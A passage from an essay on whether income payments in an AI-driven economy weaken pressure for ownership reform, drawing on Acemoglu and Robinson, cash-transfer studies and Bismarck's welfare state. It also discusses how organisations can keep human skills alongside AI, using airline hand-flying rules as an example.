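Let D be a poor person's yearly income in a democracy, and T the part of it that comes from redistribution. Let R be the yearly income that the same person could expect after a revolution, and β the weight people give to next year compared with this one. The best offer that the elite can make without giving up power is worth, per year:

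D − β(1 − q)T

If this is less than R, money can't prevent a revolution and the elite concede the vote. With invented figures of D = 100, T = 40, R = 80 and β = 0.9, the offer is worth about 75 if the poor can threaten revolution in three years out of ten, so they get the vote. If they can do so in six years out of ten, it is worth about 86, and money is enough. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) circulated a correction to the paper, so the exact boundary between the two outcomes should be treated with some caution.

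This surprisingly implies that a well-organised working class may wait longer for the vote, because the constant threat it poses makes the elite's payments reliable. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, introduced a welfare state in the 1880s but became fully democratic only in 1919, after defeat in war had brought the country close to revolution. They suggest that land reform also delayed democracy in South Korea and Taiwan. But land reform changes who owns land, so in those cases one structural reform would have postponed another.

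British history supports the fourth premise, that reform needs pressure. Parliament rejected attempts to widen the vote in the 1850s, when most members saw no need for it. After a sharp economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park, it passed the Reform Act of 1867. Taxes then rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to about 19 per cent in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 per cent in 1870 to 100 per cent in 1900. Votes for women are a partial exception, which Acemoglu and Robinson attribute mostly to changing social values, because the suffragettes campaigned hard but never seriously threatened a revolution.

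In the model, if AI left people unable ever to threaten the elite, q would be zero and the elite would concede neither votes nor money. A population that had lost its bargaining power could then lose its payments as well, which makes the extra premise more worrying. Owners as a group don't get richer by giving people money to spend in their shops, because they end up with the same money and fewer goods. This weakens the suggestion, raised by the writer Martin Ford in Mureithi's article, that owners might keep paying because they need customers.

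The model also casts doubt on the third premise. Poor people in the model act on their expectations, so money now doesn't satisfy them if they expect it to stop later. People who foresaw that AI would weaken them would therefore have more reason to demand ownership or legal rights now. The model doesn't test whether real people look that far ahead. In the model, the majority also starts without a vote, whereas people in today's democracies already have one.

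### A thousand dollars a month

The cleanest test of whether money makes people less politically active is a US experiment in which non-profit organisations gave 1,000 randomly chosen low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years, and another 2,000 people $50 a month for comparison. Broockman and colleagues (2024) studied it in *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, using surveys, interviews and official records of voter registration and turnout. They had set out their methods in advance, in *The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers*, which made it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

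The money had no effect on political participation. The researchers could rule out an increase in turnout as large as the tendency of richer Americans to vote more would predict. Recipients' political preferences, trust in government and support for democracy largely stayed the same. David Broockman wrote in December 2024 that the money didn't even make people more supportive of cash transfers. In interviews, some recipients worried that others would misuse the transfers.

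The study found little sign that relief quietens people. The closest sign was that recipients had a slightly better opinion of their state's governor. OpenResearch, which ran the study, attributes this in its *Key Findings* to recipients' improved mood, since the governor had nothing to do with the money. Recipients also felt warmer towards their own and other racial groups, by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

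These results count against the third premise, but less than they seem to. The payments couldn't reduce campaigning among people who weren't already campaigning for reform. The published findings cover voting, engagement and opinions, while the argument is about demands on employers and owners. Recipients also knew that the money didn't come from the government. OpenResearch suggests that this is why the results differ from those of earlier studies of government payments, in which people could credit politicians.

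In a 2017–2018 experiment, the Finnish government paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month and let them keep it if they found work. *Policy feedback and voter turnout*, by Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen, compares the recipients with other unemployed people, using the voting records available for about a third of each group. The payments raised turnout in the 2017 local elections by about 3 percentage points, from 36 per cent. The rise was 6 to 8 points among occasional voters, and the overall effect persisted in the national election held after the payments ended.

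Extra money probably didn't cause the rise in turnout. The basic income was about the same size as the unemployment benefit it replaced, so only people who found a job gained much, and their turnout did not rise. The increase came from those who stayed unemployed. Hirvonen and colleagues think that dropping the conditions made people trust the political system more and feel more able to influence it, though they advise caution about comparing people by whether they later found work. The experiment therefore shows that how a government pays people can affect whether they vote, but it can't show what happens when hardship ends, because for most recipients the payment relieved no more hardship than the old benefit had.

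### Bismarck's attempt to calm the workers

Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, hoped that welfare would reduce the pressure for structural reform, as the transfer argument predicts. His government had banned most activities of the socialist party in 1878. In 1883 it passed a law that gave industrial workers public health insurance, with sick pay for up to 13 weeks. Bismarck said the socialists would "blow their whistle in vain" if the state gave workers jobs and care.

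Kersting (2025), in *Bismarck's Welfare State and the Socialists*, tested whether he was right. About 35 per cent of industrial workers already had insurance through their employers or trades, so the law made much more difference in some places than in others. Kersting compared 229 Prussian constituencies over seven elections from 1874 to 1890, allowing for the possibility that places with more industrial workers were turning socialist anyway.

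The socialists gained most where the most people were newly insured. For each extra percentage point of the population that the law covered, their share of the vote rose by about 0.8 points. In 1884 the party gained about 2 points on average, and a constituency where the share of newly insured people was above average by a typical amount gained 1.6 points more than one with an average share. The parties that supported Bismarck tended to lose votes. Voters may have credited the socialists with a reform that the government would not have made without them. Bismarck told parliament that there would have been no social reform without fear of social democracy.

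The 1884 election is harder to interpret because the insurance began only afterwards, so workers voting that year were reacting to a promise of help. The socialist gains continued in 1887 and 1890, when people had the insurance. Kersting also notes that his method compares constituencies with each other, so he can't tell from it how the party would have done if there had been no reform anywhere.

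More votes don't necessarily mean more pressure for deep change. Kersting finds suggestive evidence that the party became more moderate. Its programme had called for an end to private property, but after the law it put more effort into practical reforms. It held over 1,000 events to persuade workers to join worker-run health funds, which had about 800,000 members in 1885. Strong local readership of its radical newspaper did not explain the party's gains in votes.

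A revolutionary could call this a loss of pressure, but the party's practical demands included more rights for trade unions, which would also have changed who held power. Kersting's results fit Acemoglu and Robinson's account of Germany, in which the welfare state delayed democracy but did not eliminate the workers' movement.

### Gratitude and self-defence

Payments can also strengthen the government that makes them. In 2005 a new left-wing government in Uruguay began a temporary programme for the poorest households. It paid about $70 a month, and most households also received a card for buying food. The cash alone was more than half of what applicants said they had been earning. The government used a score to decide who qualified, and households just above and just below the cut-off were almost identical.

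*Government Transfers and Political Support* (Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito, 2009) reports a survey of 1,942 such households. About 91 per cent of those that qualified preferred the government to the previous one, against 77 per cent of those that just missed out. The payments raised support by 11 to 14 percentage points, depending on the method, or by 11 to 13 in the published version (Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito, 2011). The effect was still 8 to 12 points a few months after the programme ended.

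How this affects the third premise depends on who is in office. Uruguay's government had campaigned for both structural economic reform and redistribution, so its supporters may have wanted that reform. If a government opposed to reform made similar payments, the same gratitude could help it resist reform. An "AI dividend" might also improve people's opinion of AI companies, though none of these studies examined anything similar.

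Recipients can become attached to the payment. Since 1982 Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from a public fund built on oil revenue. In a 1984 survey, 71 per cent said they would rather end the dividend than raise taxes. By 2017 only 36 per cent said so, according to Quartz's *Alaska shows even people in the most conservative states*.

Alaskans are still reluctant to tax themselves. A March 2025 poll in Data for Progress' *Oil Taxes, Rural Subsistence, Public School Funding* found that voters opposed a state income tax by 37 points but favoured higher taxes on oil by 61 to 30 per cent. However, AARP, an organisation for older Americans, found that its Alaskan members supported a graduated income tax by 18 points and a cap on the dividend by 15. The dividend can't have caused the original aversion to income tax, because Alaska abolished the tax in 1980, two years before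 the first payment. Since everyone receives the dividend, there is no comparison group to show what Alaskans would think without it. But the polls give little reason to believe that the money has made people unwilling to confront the industry that pays for it.

The best-known case of a benefit that made people more politically active is Social Security, the US public pension. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), the political scientist Andrea Campbell argued that it helped turn older Americans into one of the country's most politically active groups. It gave them income, a reason to follow politics and a shared identity around which organisations could mobilise them. Poorer pensioners usually take less part in politics than richer ones, but they were especially active on Social Security because they depended on it most. When the Reagan administration proposed cuts in 1981, pensioners protested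 and Congress resisted.

Social Security gave pensioners more political capacity, but they used it mainly to protect their pensions. AI payments might similarly create a large group of voters who defend the payments and take little interest in who owns the AI companies. These voters could still support reform if they came to see ownership as the best protection for their income.

This capacity can also take a generation to appear. Akee and colleagues studied Native American families who received a share of casino profits (*Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior*). Hirvonen and colleagues put such payments at about $4,700 a year. The money did not change how often parents voted, but children from the poorer families became more likely to vote as adults. If people's bargaining power shrinks within a decade or two, an effect this slow could come too late.

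### Why none of this tests an economy-wide transfer

Almost all of this evidence concerns the third premise, and each case differs from a national AI payment in ways that matter.

| Evidence | Premise it bears on | Main difference from an economy-wide AI transfer |
|---|---|---|
| US experiment | 3: relief reduces pressure | Private money for 1,000 people, for three years |
| Finnish experiment | 3 | Replaced a benefit of about the same size |
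| Bismarck's insurance | 3 | Covered sickness, for people whose labour employers needed |
| Uruguay | 3 | Reached about a tenth of households, temporarily |
| Alaska | 3 | Universal, but far too small to replace wages |
| Social Security | 3 | Recipients had mostly retired |
| Casino payments | 3 | Confined to particular communities |
| Votes in nineteenth-century Europe | 4: reform needs pressure | The poor had no vote and could threaten revolution |

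The experiments, like the studies of Prussia and Uruguay, compare people or places that got more help with others that got less, so they also miss any effect that both groups share. If a national payment led unions to drop their demands for a share of ownership, or led a party to leave AI companies alone, everyone in the country would be affected, and a comparison between recipients and their neighbours would show no difference.

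None of the studies took place while employers were losing their need for workers in general, so none tests the premise that makes delaying reform fatal. A better test would compare countries that responded to AI in different ways. But there would be few such countries, and they would differ in many ways besides their income transfers.

### Hardship as a source of pressure

The simplest reply to the transfer argument is that hardship is itself a harm. Withholding payments to keep people angry would leave them poor now for the sake of a reform that might never come. In the first column of the earlier table, where bargaining power stays the same, a payment that reduces pressure by a quarter delays reform by about three years. Without the payment, people would get reform sooner, but only after ten years of hardship. Liu wants other reforms and accepts that a basic income can be part of the safety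 net. She doesn't ask people to endure hardship to speed up reform.

Leaving people in hardship might not produce much pressure anyway. In the Finnish study, 36 per cent of the unemployed people who did not receive the basic income voted, compared with 57.5 per cent of all eligible voters in the same areas. Some of the Americans whom OpenResearch interviewed, with and without the larger payment, said they lacked the mental energy for politics even if they wanted to take part. Hardship can also lead people to protest, as in the British riots of 1866, but such outbreaks are hard to predict and can't be relied on to produce the reform people want.

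### Secure income and the power to bargain

Another reply is that payments could give people more bargaining power. The AI Pledge for Humanity, a campaign for a basic income funded by the gains from AI, argues that unconditional money lets people leave a bad job and bargain for a better one. A strike fund works similarly, because workers who can pay their rent can hold out longer.

A basic income strengthens workers' bargaining position differently from unemployment benefit. People lose unemployment benefit when they take a job, so an employer has to offer more than the benefit. They keep a basic income either way, so it doesn't directly raise the lowest wage they would accept, but it makes accepting the first offer less urgent.

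The evidence for this effect is weak so far. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on work in the same experiment that Broockman and colleagues used. In the July 2024 version, recipients worked a little over an hour less per week than the comparison group and did not end up in better jobs. But employers had no reason to improve conditions for 1,000 people spread across two states, most of whose co-workers received nothing. They might have to improve conditions if every worker could afford to refuse a bad job.

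AI's capabilities limit what people can gain by refusing. If an AI system can do a job for $15 an hour, an employer won't pay a person more than that for the same work, however long the person can wait. A secure income therefore adds most to people's power while employers still need them. In the small model, progress depends on pressure multiplied by power, so a payment that reduced pressure by a quarter would not slow reform if it also raised power by a third.

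The income also has to be secure. The Finnish government let its experiment end after two years, and Alaska cut its dividend during a budget crisis. People who could lose a payment by angering whoever controls it might be more careful about making demands than people who live on their wages.

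## Ways out of dependence on the quick remedy

Taking the remedy away is only one way out of dependence. This is what a government would be doing if it withheld income payments to keep people demanding reform. The loops suggest other ways, and the table applies them to the household that covers its cash shortages with loans.

| Way out | What it changes | What the household could do |
|---|---|---|
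| Weaken the side effect | Each use of the remedy does less damage | Find a lender with a lower fee |
| Protect the capacity | The remedy stops using up what the lasting solution needs | Keep the money for a training course in a separate account |
| Keep the pressure on | Effort no longer depends on how bad the symptom is | Apply for two jobs a week, even in good months |
| Speed up the fundamental solution | People need the remedy for less time | Choose a shorter course |
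| Withdraw the remedy | The symptom no longer leads to more of it | Stop borrowing |

Kim describes most ways out of this dependence as cutting or adding links in a causal loop diagram. In his example, a company responds to falling sales with promotions, which slowly damage the product's image. It also spends less on new products because revenue has dropped, so sales fall again. Kim would cut the link between revenue and product development, so that a bad quarter no longer shrinks the development budget. He would also add a link so that damage to the product's image leads to more development. He advises checking each planned change for side effects.

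A small reduction in the side effect may not be enough. In the earlier example of a fix that fails, each unit of the problem removed brought back 1.5 units. Reducing the side effect by a fifth would lower that to 1.2, so the problem would still grow, but more slowly. For the problem to shrink, the side effect has to be reduced by more than a third.

Some changes work only in combination. In the 1995 simulation of shifting the burden, neither steady effort on the fundamental solution nor a side effect that faded by 10 per cent per period was enough alone. Under the same equations, the two changes together make the symptom disappear, because the side effect stays small enough for the fundamental solution to reach the strength it needs.

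### Rebuilding before removing

Meadows advised people with a dependence they can't sustain to rebuild the system's own capacity before removing the help. She urged them to start at once, because withdrawal gets harder the longer they wait. A country might insulate its homes before it cuts its oil use, and a farmer might rotate crops before giving up pesticides. She wanted anyone intervening in a system to ask first why it was failing to correct itself and what stood in its way.

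The order matters because capacity takes time to grow. Suppose head office now settles 60 of the insurance branch's 100 monthly claims, and training enables the branch to settle 5 more each month (invented figures). If head office withdraws its experts at the same pace, they will be gone in a year and no customer will have to wait. If it withdraws them all today, 60 claims go unsettled in the first month, 55 in the second, and so on. The backlog reaches 390 claims, almost four months' work. It could easily grow larger, because adjusters with a backlog would be tempted to skip the training, just as overworked factory staff skipped maintenance.

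The main danger of depending on head office is that its help might suddenly stop, and deliberately cutting it off all at once makes that certain. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year of losing the experts, sending them away today does about as much damage as twenty years of that risk would do on average, provided the branch doesn't become more dependent in the meantime.

Gradual withdrawal can fail because the continuing help keeps the symptom mild, so people may never get round to rebuilding their own abilities. The accountants retrained only after their software had gone. A timetable can add some pressure if people believe the intervenor will keep to it. Meadows accepted that sometimes the only way is to stop all at once and bear the pain. Stopping abruptly makes most sense when the remedy is doing serious damage every day, or when people have repeatedly tried to cut down and failed.

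### Practice, drills and tests

An organisation that wants its people to be able to take over from AI can reserve some work for them to do without it. If the AI does the job better, however, the reserved work will be done less well. For example, a doctor who switches off the AI to stay in practice may miss a growth that it would have marked. Doctors could avoid this by practising on recordings of past examinations and comparing their findings with the confirmed results, much as pilots practise in a simulator.

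It is unclear how much practice people need. Even in the mathematical model behind the recommendation to do 20 per cent of tasks without AI, people lost most of their skill. Designers can also make the tool less harmful, as they did with the tutor that gave Turkish pupils hints.

A drill with the AI switched off shows whether the whole organisation can cope, which individual practice doesn't. Staff may know how to do the work but find that they can't open the records without the AI, or that nobody knows who decides which cases come first. In 2015 the US Naval Academy brought back lessons in navigating by the stars, partly because of fears that an enemy could disrupt GPS. A drill without GPS would show whether a crew could bring a ship home by the stars.

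Tests of unassisted ability show whether the practice and drills are working. These tests are most informative when people don't know in advance what they will have to do.

### What airlines ask of pilots

Aviation has the most developed rules of this kind. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has estimated that pilots use automation for 90 per cent of flight time, but they still have to take over when it fails.

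US federal regulations, in eCFR's *Pilots*, require airlines to train every pilot to fly certain manoeuvres by hand in an advanced simulator, for each type of aircraft the pilot flies. The training covers slow flight, flight without reliable speed readings, instrument departures and arrivals, and recovery from stalls, bounced landings and upsets, in which the aircraft tips or pitches far outside its normal range. Pilots must repeat it at least every two years, except for recovery from a bounced landing, which they must repeat at least every three. The rule doesn't require any hand-flying on ordinary flights.

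The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) recommends, but does not require, that airlines let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, sometimes for a whole departure or arrival. It leaves the decision to the captain and advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. It also cautions that pilots know the standard simulator exercises so well that these may not measure their true skill. It therefore suggests adding surprises, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the usual guidance.

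European regulators are more cautious about practice with passengers on board. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), recommends hand-flying where feasible, but asks airlines to assess carefully when to allow it. Some airlines require full automation at all times except take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude.

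Practice probably helps maintain skill. *Flying the Needles* (2016) compared how precisely 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an approach by hand using basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. The pilots were not randomly assigned to long or short routes, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

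Casner and colleagues found that pilots keep their handling skill better than the thinking that manual flight requires. The FAA reports a similar pattern in accidents and incidents, where errors in manual flying during unusual events were related to weak cognitive skills. A useful drill should therefore make people work out what has gone wrong, as well as do the routine work by hand.

It is much harder to say whether the rules and guidance have preserved these skills. In 2013 the FAA urged airlines to give pilots more chances to fly by hand. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) reported that the FAA had not determined whether airlines had done so and had no way to measure how often pilots flew manually. Two of the nine airlines the office's auditors visited discouraged manual flying in normal conditions, according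 to PBS's *Government not ensuring airline pilots' skills are sharp*. The audit can't show whether the simulator rule works, because airlines didn't have to comply with it until 2019.

The auditors also cited a study in which pilots flying basic manoeuvres without automation averaged between 2.4 and 3.2 on a five-point scale where the FAA's standard was 4. This appears to be the test of 30 airline pilots that Gillen describes in *Diminishing Skills?* (2010). The test revealed a weakness that ordinary flights had not exposed, though a single round of testing can't show how much skill the pilots had lost.

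More recently, Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) described a survey of just over 20 airlines in which 30 per cent admitted to knowing little about how well their pilots can fly by hand. Some respondents added that the least experienced pilots practise least, and that pilots avoid practising because they fear that the airline's flight-data monitoring will flag their deviations.

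Kim describes the same problem at a manufacturer that punished teams for late parts. The teams hid their delays until the prototype was due for testing, when almost a third of the parts weren't ready. An employer who wants people to practise without AI should probably keep the results out of their performance reviews.

### When upkeep pays

Meadows considered it a big mistake to cut emergency responses because they are rarely used and look like a waste of money. Cutting them has no visible effect in the short term, she argued, but it drastically narrows the range of conditions the system can survive. Some emergency skills do cost more than they are worth, though.

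The comparison that showed when dependence is worthwhile also shows when upkeep pays. With q as the yearly chance of an outage and L as the extra loss without skilled people, upkeep that costs c a year pays on average when:

c < q × L

Take a firm whose AI processes drug orders for hospitals. It employs 40 people who could process them by hand, at $100,000 each a year. Two hours of practice in a 40-hour week costs $5,000 per person, or $200,000 for all of them. Suppose that there is a 5 per cent chance each year of a long outage, in which 40 skilled people would prevent $10 million of losses. Eight people could handle the most urgent orders and prevent $4 million. The hospitals and their patients would bear 70 per cent of any loss, and the firm the rest. (All of these figures are invented.)

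| People who keep in practice | Yearly cost | Average yearly loss prevented | The firm's share of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $40,000 | $200,000 | $60,000 |
| 40 | $200,000 | $500,000 | $150,000 |

Society does best if all 40 people keep in practice, which saves $300,000 a year more than it costs. The firm gains $20,000 a year from keeping eight of them in practice but would lose $50,000 a year by doing the same for all 40, so it has a reason to stop at eight.

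Competition may push it lower still. A rival that keeps nobody in practice saves $40,000 a year and has about a 60 per cent chance of going ten years without an outage. Until one happens, it can charge less and will look better run. Its managers may have left by then, and if an outage would bankrupt the firm anyway, its owners can't lose more than the firm is worth.

A rule that applies to every competitor removes the advantage of skipping upkeep, as the simulator rule does for US airlines. Making firms pay for their customers' losses would also help, though only up to the point where they go bankrupt. The case for a rule is stronger if rival firms rely on the same AI model, because an outage would then stop all of them at once. Hospitals could not switch to another supplier, so L would be larger than any one firm would expect from its own records.

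Nobody knows the true chance of such an outage, but according to the formula, the cost of the practice for all 40 people exceeds its benefit to society only if that chance is below 2 per cent a year.

### Payments that include some of the reform

If income transfers do weaken the pressure for reform, one response is to put part of the reform into the same law as the payment.

A public fund that owned shares in AI companies could pay citizens from the profits. Whether it also gave them power would depend on who voted the shares. Alaska's fund pays residents a dividend without giving them a say in the oil companies. Norway's oil fund pays no individual dividends but votes at the shareholder meetings of thousands of companies, usually with a small stake in each.

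Sweden went further in 1984 by setting up wage-earner funds, which had employee representatives on their boards and bought company shares, partly with money from a tax on profits. The original union plan would gradually have given workers control of large firms, but parliament passed a much weaker version, and a centre-right government elected in 1991 abolished the funds. Opponents can therefore take back a stake in ownership if they win power before it has grown large.

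People may lose bargaining power over time, which is a reason to transfer voting rights to them early. If their power halves every ten years, in twenty years they will have only a quarter of today's power to enforce a promise of shares. The elites in Acemoglu and Robinson's model faced the same problem with their promises of money.

Governments can also tie payments to bargaining rights. In Sweden, Denmark and Finland, funds closely linked to unions have long provided unemployment insurance with state support, which gives workers a reason to join a union. Union membership there has stayed high by international standards. After the Swedish government sharply raised the funds' fees in 2007, the share of employees in unions fell from 77 per cent in 2006 to 71 per cent in 2008. This suggests that relief can strengthen an organisation that bargains for people, and that a government can weaken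 it by changing the terms of the relief. The approach would help most while employers still need workers.

Review dates are meant to bring reform back onto the agenda after relief has made it less urgent. Their effect depends on what happens if legislators do nothing. The US Congress expanded the child tax credit for 2021 only and then let the expansion lapse. The government's supplemental measure of child poverty rose from 5.2 per cent in 2021 to 12.4 per cent in 2022, partly because other pandemic aid also ended. Legislators who opposed renewal only had to wait for the deadline, which put pressure on the families who needed the money.

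A law could reverse this. The payments would continue after the review date, and a further block of voting shares would pass to the public, unless legislators decided otherwise. Delay would then hurt the owners of AI companies instead of the people receiving payments. The owners would lobby hard to remove the clause before the review date.

No government has tried such a clause with AI payments. The Swedish and Norwegian cases show that these institutions can exist, but both economies still needed most people's labour. These cases provide no direct evidence on whether a payment combined with reform would keep people pressing for more.

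### When the quick remedy should continue

Some harm is too urgent to wait for a lasting solution. Kim points out that when someone is bleeding, the most effective immediate action is to stop the bleeding. A family about to lose its home needs money this month, even if a change in who owns AI companies would help it more in ten years. Relief can continue while people work on the slower solution, as long as they protect the time and money it needs.

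Sometimes nobody knows of a fundamental solution. Most people with type 1 diabetes take insulin for life because they would die without it and no cure is available to them. It makes sense to fund research into a cure, but not to reduce anyone's insulin in the hope of speeding up that research. The same applies to income payments if nobody knows which reform would give people a secure living once AI did most of the work.

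Relief can also continue indefinitely if the intervenor is reliable. Meadows wrote that some systems do need an intervenor. Few city households could find clean water for themselves, but they have no reason to practise, because the utility has engineers, reserves and a legal duty to supply them. An intervenor that rarely makes mistakes can still be unreliable, because it might stop helping. The accountants, for example, lost their software even though it was accurate.
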